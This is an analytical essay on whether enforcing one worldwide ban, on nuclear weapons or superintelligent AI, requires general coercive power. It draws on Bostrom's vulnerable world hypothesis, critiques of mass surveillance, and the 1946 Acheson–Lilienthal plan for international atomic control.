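# Whether enforcing a single global prohibition requires general coercive power

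## The argument and the terms it uses

A single-purpose authority is an international body whose only mandate is to enforce one prohibition. Governments, scientists and campaigners have proposed bodies of roughly this kind for atomic weapons since 1946, and more recently for artificial intelligence (AI). Critics have objected for almost as long that no such body could stay limited. They argue that it would need spies, police and soldiers to stop violators everywhere, and that these people could do much more than enforce one ban.

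The case for such a body is that some technologies might let a single user cause a catastrophe for everyone. Theft is illegal everywhere and still happens, yet societies carry on. A ban that must never be broken is much harder to keep. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in passing in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that when many actors each have some independent chance of taking a step, the chance that at least one of them takes it approaches certainty as their number grows. If 200 actors each had a 1 per cent chance of breaking a ban in a given year, the chance of at least one violation that year would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. With five actors it would be about 5 per cent. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many people or states could make the forbidden thing. A chokepoint, meaning a rare and visible input such as uranium or advanced AI chips, can keep that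 number small.

Advocates of a ban on superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) reason the same way. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a halt has to cover all countries because the less cautious would otherwise carry on. They guess that a US pause alone might delay superintelligence by around six months. Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, wrote in PoliticsHome that a superintelligent system would endanger the country that built it as much as the rest of the world. If he is right, a single violation would do more harm, but any government that believes him also has a selfish reason to comply.

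### Mandate, means and force

A body's *mandate* is the set of ends that the law allows it to pursue. Its *means* are the information, staff, legal powers and force that it can use. Drafters can set a mandate in one sentence of a treaty, but the means take years to build, and reinterpreting that sentence does not reduce them.

An authority's mandate can be larger or smaller than its means. Herbert Briggs (1947), in *The Problem of World Government*, an editorial comment in a law journal, was concerned with large mandates and weak means. He thought that even if a charter gave a world state supreme powers in 1948, the gap between its legal authority and political reality would make it futile. The objection to single-purpose authorities concerns the opposite mismatch, a small mandate with large means.

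Briggs also saw that the size of a mandate matters less than who can change it. He was replying to Thomas Finletter, an American advocate of a world government limited to the powers "necessary to stop war". For Briggs, a body is a world state if it can define the limits of its own authority, however little it chooses to do, and only an "international government" if a treaty confers and limits its authority. On this view, an authority stays limited to a single purpose only while someone else defines its powers.

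In practice, the distinction between limited and general authority is less clear. Briggs himself cited the UN Security Council's decision to keep a dispute between the Soviet Union and Iran on its agenda after both states had asked it to drop the matter, as an example of an organisation enlarging its authority at its members' expense. Some bans also need constant redrafting. The economist Robin Hanson says in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* that no natural line divides AI from other software. If he is right, whoever updates the definition of forbidden AI has a fair amount of a legislator's power, even under a very short treaty.

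*General coercive power* consists of means that would let their holder compel people and states on many matters, whatever its mandate says. The definition concerns what the holder could do, so a body can have general coercive power without abusing it. One way to apply the definition is to imagine giving the body a different order, with the same staff, equipment and legal powers, and ask whether it could carry that order out. An armoured division could be used to collect a tax or close a newspaper, whereas Geiger counters could not. Because "many matters" is vague and general coercive power comes in degrees, some bodies will be borderline cases.

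The *monopoly of force* is narrower and more formal. The German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the body that alone may legitimately use violence, or license others to use it, in its territory. Thomas Hobbes had come close to this in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), he gave the classic formulation of sovereignty as supreme legal coercive authority over a population and a territory. General coercive power does not require such a monopoly. A superpower can coerce many smaller countries on many matters while their own police keep order, and a world body might do the same. People who warn that a ban needs a "world government" sometimes mean a monopoly of force and sometimes only general coercive power, which is a weaker and more plausible requirement.

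### The argument in five premises

With those terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The ban must hold everywhere, almost without exception, because a single violation could be enough for catastrophe.
2. Some violators will hide. Someone must therefore find hidden violations, and that takes intelligence: inspections, informants, records, surveillance.
3. Some violators will refuse to stop. Someone must therefore be able to stop them, which takes police where the violators are persons and superior force where they are states.
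4. These means can serve ends other than the ban.
5. Their holder will sooner or later use them for other ends, and limits on paper will not prevent it.

The conclusion is that a body created to enforce one ban ends up as something close to a general government.

Some older versions of the argument were shorter. Time's *Freedom from Attack*, on a proposal for an international police force, reasoned that the world's political quarrels must be settled by legislation if they are not to be settled by force. A world policeman backed only by a world court could therefore never keep the peace. He would also need a legislature and an executive, so the idea of a police force "inexorably raises" all the problems of a complete world government. This reasoning works best for a ban on war, because wars grow out of quarrels about borders, trade and much else, and an enforcer who forbids the fighting must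 then deal with the quarrels. It is less convincing for a ban on making a particular object, since inspectors can count centrifuges, for example, without deciding who owns a province.

The word "someone" leaves a gap in the five-premise version too. The ban requires that for every violator there be some enforcer able to stop it, but critics fear a single enforcer able to stop every violator. If S(e, v) means that enforcer e can stop violator v, the requirement is ∀v ∃e S(e, v) and the conclusion critics fear is ∃e ∀v S(e, v). A single all-powerful enforcer would meet the requirement, but so would many enforcers with a different one for each violator, and premises 1 to 3 do not rule out that arrangement.

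In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed an early design of the crowd kind, a federation of European princes with no army above them, who would all take up arms together, at common expense, against any member that broke the treaty (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This design is weakest when the strongest member breaks the treaty. To stop that member, the others must be stronger in combination and act as one, and while they do, they hold something like the superior force that the design was meant to avoid. Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, has this weakness in mind when he calls "unauthorized violence by rogue Great Powers" the key problem for any arrangement looser than a world state. Campbell Craig quotes the phrase in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), a survey of the debate.

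The strength of premise 4 depends on what the ban controls. The LessWrong essay *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* contrasts uranium with AI chips. In bulk, non-depleted uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and a regulator can police the supply without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, so whoever controls access to them has some influence over whatever people do with them.

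### Two claims that people run together

The five premises contain two separate claims. The *necessity claim*, which rests on premises 1 to 3, is that nobody can enforce the prohibition unless someone holds general coercive power over everyone it binds. The *expansion claim*, which rests on premises 4 and 5, is that whoever holds the means acquired to enforce one prohibition will in time use them for wider ends. Premise 4 also supports the necessity claim, because superior force counts as *general* power only if its holder could use it for other purposes, as the holder of an army almost certainly could.

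Even if the necessity claim is true, the expansion claim may be false. An enforcer that has to be stronger than any state may still keep to its task, because its constitution divides its power or because it lacks the usual excuses for enlarging it. Daniel Deudney, a political theorist who favours a small federal world republic, relies partly on the second reason. He argues in *Bounding Power* that states grow tyrannical by pointing to foreign enemies, and that a world government would have none. This may not be enough, since rulers can also point to internal enemies, and a body that hunts for secret violators can easily find suspects. But someone can accept both premises 1 to 3 and Deudney's view without contradiction.

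The reverse combination is just as coherent. A ban might need only a few hundred inspectors, a register of equipment and some export controls, and the agency that runs them might still expand its scope. Hanson notes that many regulatory agencies have slowly done so even where neither public opinion nor the relevant technology changed. The usual larger example is the growth of the American federal government, which some supporters of world government have conceded. One of them wrote in *World Government* (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1948) that the states of 1787 had granted the centre only certain specific powers, and that court rulings and constitutional amendments had since enlarged these until the federal government differed little from any other full government. He proposed starting with a body even more restricted than the one of 1787, although by his own account the earlier restrictions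 had not lasted.

The same example shows that expansion can happen in two ways. Officials may use their means outside the mandate, as when a police force spies on the government's critics. Or the mandate may grow by lawful steps until it fits the means, which is what the Dartmouth writer described. Premise 5 covers both, but the defences differ, because courts can restrain officials who break the rules but are little help when the courts themselves are widening those rules.

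The two claims also require different evidence. A single ban that held for a long time without general coercive power would count heavily against the necessity claim, at least for technologies of that kind, but would be almost no evidence about expansion. Testing the expansion claim requires a record of how enforcers used their means over the years. The claim must also specify when the expansion would happen and how large it would be. A prediction that enforcement will expand "in time" is very hard to refute without a date, and expanding it from nuclear weapons to nuclear fuel is a much smaller matter than expanding it from nuclear weapons to elections.

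Whether a ban requires general coercive power also depends on how long it must last. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, gives what is probably the fullest AI version of the claim, but only for long bans. He thinks a global police state is plausibly the only way to sustain a pause for more than a few decades, because training powerful AI keeps getting cheaper, though he calls this conclusion uncertain. Barnett also notes that the objection can be read as showing either that such a ban is infeasible or that it would be terrible if it worked. These are different worries. If nobody will consent to the necessary power, the ban fails, and the result is wasted effort plus whatever harm the ban would have prevented. Tyranny is a risk only if people do consent, or if somebody imposes the power on them.

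### Three test cases

The first case is an inspectorate with no police. Its staff may enter certain sites, take samples and publish their findings, but have no other powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check civil nuclear sites and report to governments, is close to this. Hanson describes most global regulators so far in similar terms, as able to scold or nudge a nation but not to force it to comply. Such an inspectorate has a narrow mandate and narrow means. Its inspectors could not collect a tax if told to, so they do not hold general coercive power.

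A defender of the necessity claim will answer that inspectors do not enforce the ban. They supply the detection in premise 2, and someone with force has to back their reports. That is fair, but the force may come from a group of governments that already have armies, in which case the ban creates no new central coercive power. Inspectors can still do some harm, because what they learn in a country's laboratories could be useful to a hostile military or a rival firm. Premise 4 can therefore apply to information alone.

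An army with a one-line mandate can still hold general coercive power, as defined above. Imagine a treaty that creates a force no state can match, with a charter that reads only "prevent any state from building nuclear weapons". This force holds general coercive power from its first day, even if its commanders never stray from the charter, because troops who can seize an enrichment plant can also seize a parliament. It does not have a monopoly of force as long as national police and courts go on working under national law. The short mandate provides no protection in itself, so any protection depends on who commands the troops, who pays them and who could disband them.

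The troops also have to come from some country. Briggs argued that any "collective might of the world community" has a geographical location and, on examination, turns out to belong to Russia, America or some other nation. A one-line army could therefore be misused by its own commanders or by whichever government gains control of it.

In the remaining case, existing states enforce the ban at home. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill of this sort on 3 September 2026, becoming the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a cabinet-level agency to monitor advanced systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that breaks the ban would face the "corporate death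 penalty" and a person up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using tools such as export controls. In Britain, Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would similarly create criminal offences at home and require the government to seek a global ban, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The British government will not back it, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

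A domestic ban satisfies half of the necessity claim, because the state holds general coercive power over the people its law binds and held it long before anyone thought of the ban. The new agency adds information and a new offence to what the police and courts could already do. The expansion worry still applies locally, since the agency could outgrow its brief like any other. But a domestic ban gives the state no power over a foreign government that declines to pass the same law. The hard part of the necessity claim is therefore about states. Nobody holds general coercive power over all of them today, and the open question is whether a worldwide ban would require somebody to.

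### From the atomic bomb to AI

The modern debate began with Hiroshima. Richard Fagley observed in *World Government vs. World Community* (April 1946) that the atomic bomb had revived a number of idealistic efforts for world government. Craig dates the collapse of those hopes to the end of that year, when the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic weapons failed. Some groups continued to campaign, including United World Federalists, which wanted a limited world government strong enough to prevent war. In 1953 it called for amending the UN Charter to achieve universal, enforced disarmament, as The Harvard Crimson (1955) recounted. The idea returned in official policy between 1960 and 1963, when Western plans for general disarmament came to include a world force that no state could challenge. Bloomfield (1963), in his *Foreword* to a set of papers on the subject, called this "limited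 world government (without labeling it that)". Bostrom's 2019 paper extended the reasoning from nuclear weapons to any invention of comparable danger. The AI proposals followed from 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on AI risk, called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs. By September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations were calling for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls in *Statement*, a response for the Future of Life Institute, and asked for practical solutions.

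People who accept the necessity claim, or something near it, draw different conclusions from it. Wendt expects a world state to arrive whether or not anyone seeks it. The American realists Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau concluded around 1960 that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary but, according to Craig, could not say how to create one. Deudney wants the federal republic described above, and *New Thinking on an Old Dream* likewise defends a world government much less centralised and powerful than people usually imagine. Barnett and Hanson start from similar premises and conclude that a long AI pause is a bad bet unless the danger is very great.

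Those who object to the power itself draw on Immanuel Kant. He feared that a universal monarchy would be a "soulless despotism" and would then decay into anarchy as its laws lost force over so wide a territory. He preferred a federation of free states. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* gives the modern libertarian version of the objection, which is that people can now leave a bad government by moving but could hardly ever escape a global state.

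The remaining camps doubt that a ban needs a new central power. Advocates of "global governance", such as Anthony McGrew and David Held, would gradually strengthen existing international institutions, and Held insists on democratic control over them. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* proposes using ordinary treaties and cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98 per cent of the world's nations have ratified. Scher and colleagues would have a coalition led by the United States and China enforce the ban through its members' own agencies. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* would rely on the supply chain, where a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that every top-tier AI chip requires.

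## How much surveillance a ban needs

According to premise 2, some violators will hide, so someone has to look for them. That is true of almost any ban, but some bans need far more surveillance than others. Inspectors can watch twenty large factories without having much power over anyone else, but watching every kitchen in the world would require extensive power over the general population. How far premise 2 supports the necessity claim therefore depends on how many people or states could make the forbidden thing, how visible its ingredients are, how long it takes to make, and how many violations the world could survive.

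### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this calculation are illustrations rather than estimates. Let A be the expected number of attempts per year, and let m be the miss rate, the share of attempts the enforcer fails to stop in time. The expected number of successes per year is then A × m.

Suppose that only 20 plants in the world could make the forbidden weapon, and that their owners together make an average of one attempt a year. If an enforcer catches 99 per cent of attempts, an average of one a century will succeed.

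Now suppose that anyone could make the weapon at home. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the penalty. In a world of 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If each of them tries once a year, an enforcer that catches 99 per cent misses 80 a year. To get back to 0.01 successes a year, it can miss only about 1.25 attempts in a million (0.01 ÷ 8,000).

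Even one success a century may be too many, because it implies a chance of about 39 per cent (1 − e^(−0.5)) of at least one success within 50 years. If a single violation could end civilisation, 99 per cent detection is therefore too low even for 20 plants. If the world could absorb ten violations a year, the miss rate for 8,000 annual attempts could be as high as 1 in 800. Police forces do not come close to that against ordinary crime, but it is a thousand times less demanding than the 1.25 in a million needed to limit successes to one a century.

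A ban is easier to enforce when breaking it takes a long time. If a secret plant takes seven years to build, and the enforcer has an even chance of noticing it each year, the chance of missing it is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8 per cent. Even mediocre intelligence would then detect more than 99 per cent of such plants. This calculation overstates the chance of detection because it treats the years as independent, and a state that hid its plant well last year will probably hide it well this year. A weapon that takes an afternoon to make may give the enforcer only one chance to detect it. The enforcer would need 20 even chances to get the miss rate down to 1.25 in a million.

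Surveillance also produces false alarms. A false alarm at one of 20 plants leads to an awkward visit. A system that watches 8 billion people and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of them each year produces 800,000 innocent suspects alongside the 8,000 real ones, a ratio of a hundred to one. Bostrom uses the same ratio when he predicts that, after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter.

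A chokepoint keeps the number of attempts small. An input works as one if nobody can do without it, it comes from few places and handling it in quantity is hard to hide. It also helps if ordinary trade uses little of it, because violators can otherwise hide among lawful buyers. Uranium met these conditions well enough that Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) based a plan for world control on it in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. Uranium was the only natural substance that could maintain a chain reaction, rich deposits seemed to occur only under special geological conditions, and commerce had little use for it. Protection would be vastly more difficult, they wrote, if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Thorium cannot maintain a chain reaction without uranium, but anyone with a fair amount of uranium can use thorium to make more explosive material,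 so they proposed to control thorium too, as a margin against leaks.

Some dangerous technologies have no chokepoint, and existing chokepoints can weaken. Bostrom points out that restricting materials fails when too much of the economy needs them or when they are already widespread by the time somebody has the dangerous idea. He would discourage research into laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium that could use less energy or a smaller plant, because the size and cost of enrichment are among the main barriers to making a bomb. The wartime enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were huge and used enormous amounts of power. Barnard and colleagues thought this would probably always be true of enrichment plants, but added that it was "not a law of nature".

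### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's 2019 paper is the fullest argument that some technologies would have no chokepoint to control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, roughly the world as it is, has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing highly illegal things. The world cannot reliably solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at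 stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. "Devastation" means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

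Bostrom's leading example is the "easy nukes" thought experiment. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because he could not have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would have guessed the reason. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but could hardly have confiscated metal. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, many cities burn, people abandon the rest, and the authorities enforce a ban on the materials with paid informers, police raids on homes and execution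 on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

Whether the world counts as vulnerable depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how destructive it is, much as the calculation above depends on both the number of attempts and the tolerable number of successes. If a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to make and yielded only a few kilotons, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive and the world might not count as vulnerable. It would count if the same five people could, in a year, make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release.

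Easy destruction is only one of four types of vulnerability that he distinguishes.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Source of the danger | What he thinks would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Extremely effective preventive policing, and global governance where a state will not provide it |
| Type-2a | "Safe first strike" | A few powerful states gain by using a devastating weapon first | Global governance |
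| Type-2b | "Worse global warming" | Very many people each do slight harm for ordinary reasons such as money | Regulation, with global governance to stop free-riding |
| Type-0 | "Surprising strangelets" (an experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet) | A hidden risk that even well-coordinated users overlook | More caution, though he thinks this a weak remedy |

### When Bostrom thinks mass surveillance is necessary

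To show what intensive policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI programs classify what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. When the programs detect something suspicious, they pass the feed to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately. He calculates that at about $140 a person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output, and he thinks the savings on ordinary crime might cover this.

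Bostrom lists the dangers of such a system only briefly, because he expects readers to know them already. It could protect a despot from rebellion or allow an intolerant majority to hunt down people with unpopular beliefs. People who feel that everything they say is on record may become blandly conventional. A world government might also fall under the wrong ideology and never again permit the experiments that would show a better way.

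"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" says in its policy summary that civilisation would need ubiquitous, real-time, worldwide surveillance to have a *general* capacity to deal with Type-1 inventions. This is a narrower claim than the proposal many readers remember, which is to put cameras on everyone. The body of the paper is more tentative, saying that such surveillance "may" be necessary to stabilise a Type-1 vulnerability. The relevant case combines a method of mass destruction that is very easy and already widely known, materials that are everywhere and cannot quickly be withdrawn, and people whom no threat of punishment will stop.

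For the other types, he mostly says the opposite. Polluters in "worse global warming" do their damage slowly and visibly, so a state can punish them afterwards, and it does not matter if a few escape. He makes an exception for harms of this kind that are very hard to observe or that spread the way mob behavior does. Against a state tempted to strike first, he finds it less clear how watching citizens would help. He thinks it could even make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments with strong control over their own people. The remedy there is an agreement between states, with enough inspection to guarantee that nobody rebuilds the weapon. That inspection might be very intrusive for a laboratory, but it does not require anyone to wear a camera.

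Bostrom allows for lighter measures even in Type-1 cases. A dangerous biological technique might at first be usable only by experts in one kind of laboratory, and screening the staff could then delay misuse by several years. A small number of closely monitored companies could sell synthetic DNA as a service, so nobody else would need to own the machines. He warns that these measures cover only some scenarios and may not last.

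Bostrom asks what would give the world general protection against black balls, including ones nobody has thought of. An authority that enforces a single prohibition, by contrast, knows what it is looking for and can choose its methods accordingly. Bostrom's case for watching everyone applies to such an authority only if the banned thing is easy to make, already known and made from common materials. Nuclear weapons do not meet that description, as he notes ("We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard").

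Where the description fits, the result only partly supports the necessity claim. In Bostrom's scheme each state watches its own citizens, so no world police force is needed. But if one person anywhere can kill billions, even one state that declines to watch its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, endangers everyone. Bostrom calls such a state delinquent and concludes that something must be able to compel it. He accepts that either a dominant superpower or a world institution could do this. Either would hold general coercive power, or something close to it.

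Bostrom also argues that waiting may be dangerous, because a surveillance system takes years to build and there may be only hours or days of warning. He considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests a design in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice.

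### The critics

Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom's paper soon after it appeared, in a post on his blog Overcoming Bias titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He accepted the search for unfamiliar benefits of stronger government, but thought Bostrom should have looked equally hard for unfamiliar harms. He also doubted that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, the trend that makes the hypothesis feel urgent. People in technology often warn of this trend, but Hanson had never seen anyone show a data series with it. He quoted the futures researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons in 2018 using a standard index of lethality. Sandberg found that nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle are about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams. One reader objected that someone who steals a weapon doesn't pay to build it.

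Hanson's point about data is a good argument against calling for mass surveillance now on the grounds that individuals are steadily getting deadlier. It is weaker against the hypothesis, which is about one future invention that breaks the pattern, because a flat trend up to 2018 cannot rule that out. Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". A government that designs its institutions around an extreme and unlikely disaster may bring on a different one. He thinks it may be very hard to weigh an extreme scenario that calls for more government against one that calls for less, and better data would not remove that difficulty.

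The astronomer Milan Ćirković accepts much more of Bostrom's framework, but in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* he complains that Bostrom treats invention as a lottery. He proposes that researchers map the space of possible technologies, identify the dangerous branches and leave them unexplored. If it worked, this would replace surveillance of everybody with restrictions on a few lines of research. But the map would also be useful to the apocalyptic residual, and Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself create danger by spreading information.

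Ćirković's second objection is that surveillance may create more of the people it is meant to catch. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against the human race because of the brutality of the Cultural Revolution. Creeping totalitarianism could radicalise more people, who would then seem to justify more surveillance. This mechanism is plausible, though the main evidence for it here is a novel. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe with a given technology. By the same reasoning, a surveillance state that doubled their number would raise the risk by a similarly small amount. Surveillance would have to multiply their number many times over to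 defeat its purpose.

Ćirković also defends Bostrom against critics who, he thinks, have misunderstood him. As Ćirković reads the paper, the measures Bostrom considers grow with the size of the threat, and something like the panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world.

### Why the planners of 1946 rejected inspection

The first detailed, practical attempt to work out how little policing a ban could need was about nuclear weapons. In January 1946 the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare for negotiations at the United Nations. The committee recruited five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity producer. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General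 Electric. Their work is usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

The consultants unanimously concluded that a treaty would offer no prospect of security if it outlawed atomic bombs but let every country develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes, with inspectors to check compliance. They had started with this idea, as most people did.

Barnard and colleagues started from the problem that producing nuclear power and making a bomb involve many of the same steps. An inspector at a national plant would find legal equipment and have to judge what its owners meant to do with it. Barnard and colleagues thought that every stage from ore to weapon would need some control, and that control at any single stage would not be reliable enough by itself. The inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they were inspecting. An agency that only inspected would soon fall behind the science,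 and its inspectors would not know how to look for a factory built on a principle they had never heard of.

The consultants estimated that guarding against diversion at one diffusion plant, where uranium is enriched as a gas, would take 300 inspectors. Twenty such plants would need 6,000, fewer than the police force of a very large city, so the number of inspectors alone would not have ruled out inspection. The work itself was a greater problem. Inspectors would have to check people of every rank as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists and engineers, probably including students, were working. They would also see industrial secrets. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that able people would want a job that consisted of looking for bad faith, and feared it would attract the sort of man who had joined the squads that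 enforced Prohibition.

National rivalry was behind all of this. If each country had its own plants, each would suspect the others of cheating, and the suspicion would itself be a reason to start a secret programme. Inspectors would then be working against governments with strong motives to deceive, bribe or obstruct them. The consultants in effect accepted a version of premise 2 but concluded, unusually, that if policing a lawful national industry took too much surveillance, that industry should be smaller.

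### Illegal on sight

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would carry out all the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium, and run the mines, refineries, uranium enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. It alone would conduct research into atomic explosives.

The plan would have made violations easier to detect by allowing only the Authority to mine uranium. Anyone else's mine would be a violation, whatever its owners intended. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says, "It is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". Nobody would need to follow the ore to find out whether it ended up in a bomb, because opening a mine or building a separation plant would be a "red light" in itself. It is much easier to discover an operation that should not exist at all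 than unlawful activity within a lawful one.

The plan would have lowered the miss rate in the earlier calculation in several ways. Violators would have no legal mines to hide among, which would also reduce false alarms. A secret bomb programme would have to get through mining, refining, enrichment or plutonium production, and assembly, and each stage would be a separate chance to catch it. The earliest signal would come from a mine, long before anyone had a weapon. The Authority could also design its plants so that auditors could easily track the material, and avoid ore deposits that were hard to audit.

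The Authority would still need to do some inspection. Its geologists would need access to national territory and the right to return to any region as knowledge improved. If the Authority suspected a secret plant somewhere it had no right to enter, it would take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to let the inspectors in. The consultants thought this limited enough for sovereign states to accept. They expected the Authority's engineers to do much of the remaining inspection while visiting national reactors to give technical advice.

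Members of Acheson's own committee were less sure. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, recounts that James Conant and General Leslie Groves, senior figures in the wartime bomb project, thought the consultants had played down the need for inspection too much. Conant considered freedom of access vital. Another member, John McCloy, wondered whether the plan might be a way "to alter Russia's closed society". Acheson discouraged the idea, but it illustrates premise 4, because McCloy had thought of another use for the inspectorate before it existed.

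### What stayed in national hands

The consultants wanted the Authority to run only some atomic activities. They sorted activities by whether they could physically contribute much to a bomb, giving little weight to anyone's good intentions, and left those they considered safe to governments and private firms.

The clearest example was the use of radioactive tracers in medicine and science, which the consultants saw no reason to limit. They would also let countries build small research reactors, too weak to produce a significant amount of explosive. Power stations of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts were a marginal case. The Authority would license these, lease them fuel and inspect them often. The consultants estimated that a government that seized the fuel from one might take two or three years to turn it into a small number of weapons.

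Much of this depended on "denaturing", or adding a contaminant to uranium or plutonium so that it could still fuel a reactor but not readily make a bomb. Removing the contaminant would take a complex plant and considerable skill, which would give the world time to react. Denaturing was largely a forecast and turned out to be a poor one, as Wu reports that 25 years later nobody had demonstrated it in practice. Expectations about geology also proved wrong, because prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946. A plan meant to avoid heavy policing could therefore have ended up needing more of it for purely technical reasons. Without denaturing, national power reactors would have been more dangerous than the consultants supposed, and the Authority would have had to take over more of them or inspect them more closely.

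The line between safe and dangerous would have moved anyway, as the consultants said repeatedly. They wanted the charter to settle the obvious cases and to say who would decide the rest. Some decisions might go back to the member states, some to an organ of the United Nations such as the Security Council, and some to the Authority's own administrators. Under Herbert Briggs's test, a body that defines the limits of its own authority is a world state, so leaving these decisions to the administrators could have made the Authority one.

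### The Soviet objection

Bernard Baruch turned the report into a formal American proposal in June 1946, adding punishments that no veto could block. Soviet delegates objected to much of it and wanted existing bombs destroyed before anyone signed a control treaty. Of their objections, the one to international ownership bears on surveillance. In a March 1947 speech to the Security Council, covered in *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, Andrei Gromyko argued that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs. He said the logical conclusion of international management would be countries splitting the profits according to their shares. Andrei Vyshinsky later added that the control body could easily paralyse the development of many countries.

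The Soviet Union was building its own bomb, so it had other reasons to resist. But American businessmen disliked international ownership as well. Wu describes mining executives who sought out Baruch to argue against it. One predicted that international administration would upset wages and be very hard to manage. John Hancock, a member of Baruch's team, pointed out that some countries obtained uranium as a by-product of mining that mattered greatly to their economies, and he thought they would never accept foreign ownership of it. Baruch therefore proposed that the Authority have "dominion" over raw materials, a vaguer word that left room for national mines under international supervision. That concession gave up part of the advantage of a strict ownership rule, under which any national mine would have been a clear violation.

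The consultants themselves had listed the questions that Gromyko's objection raises. They asked how the Authority would compensate countries for their ore, and which mines would stay open if the world needed only some of them. Reactors that make plutonium also produce vast amounts of heat and power, so somebody would have to decide where to put them and who could buy the electricity. The consultants believed that practical answers existed but left most of them to later negotiators.

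These decisions would have mattered more as atomic energy grew. The consultants calculated that every kilowatt from a "safe" national reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous international one, because the international plants would make the fuel. About half of all atomic power would therefore have come from the Authority's own plants, and the rest would have depended on fuel only the Authority could supply. France later generated most of its electricity from nuclear plants. Under the 1946 plan, a country in that position would have relied on an international agency for most of its electricity.

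Ownership by the Authority would have narrowed coercion, but it would also have replaced some police power with economic power. It would have greatly reduced the need to question scientists, search factories and guess at motives, and the consultants were right to count that as a gain for freedom. But it would also have created an agency able to favour or punish whole economies, which for some countries would have come close to general coercive power. If the Authority had been told to make a government change its tax laws, it could have threatened to withhold fuel, close a mine or build the next power plant elsewhere. Most countries ran on coal in 1946 and could have ignored the threat, but a country that depended on atomic power might have found it nearly impossible to resist.

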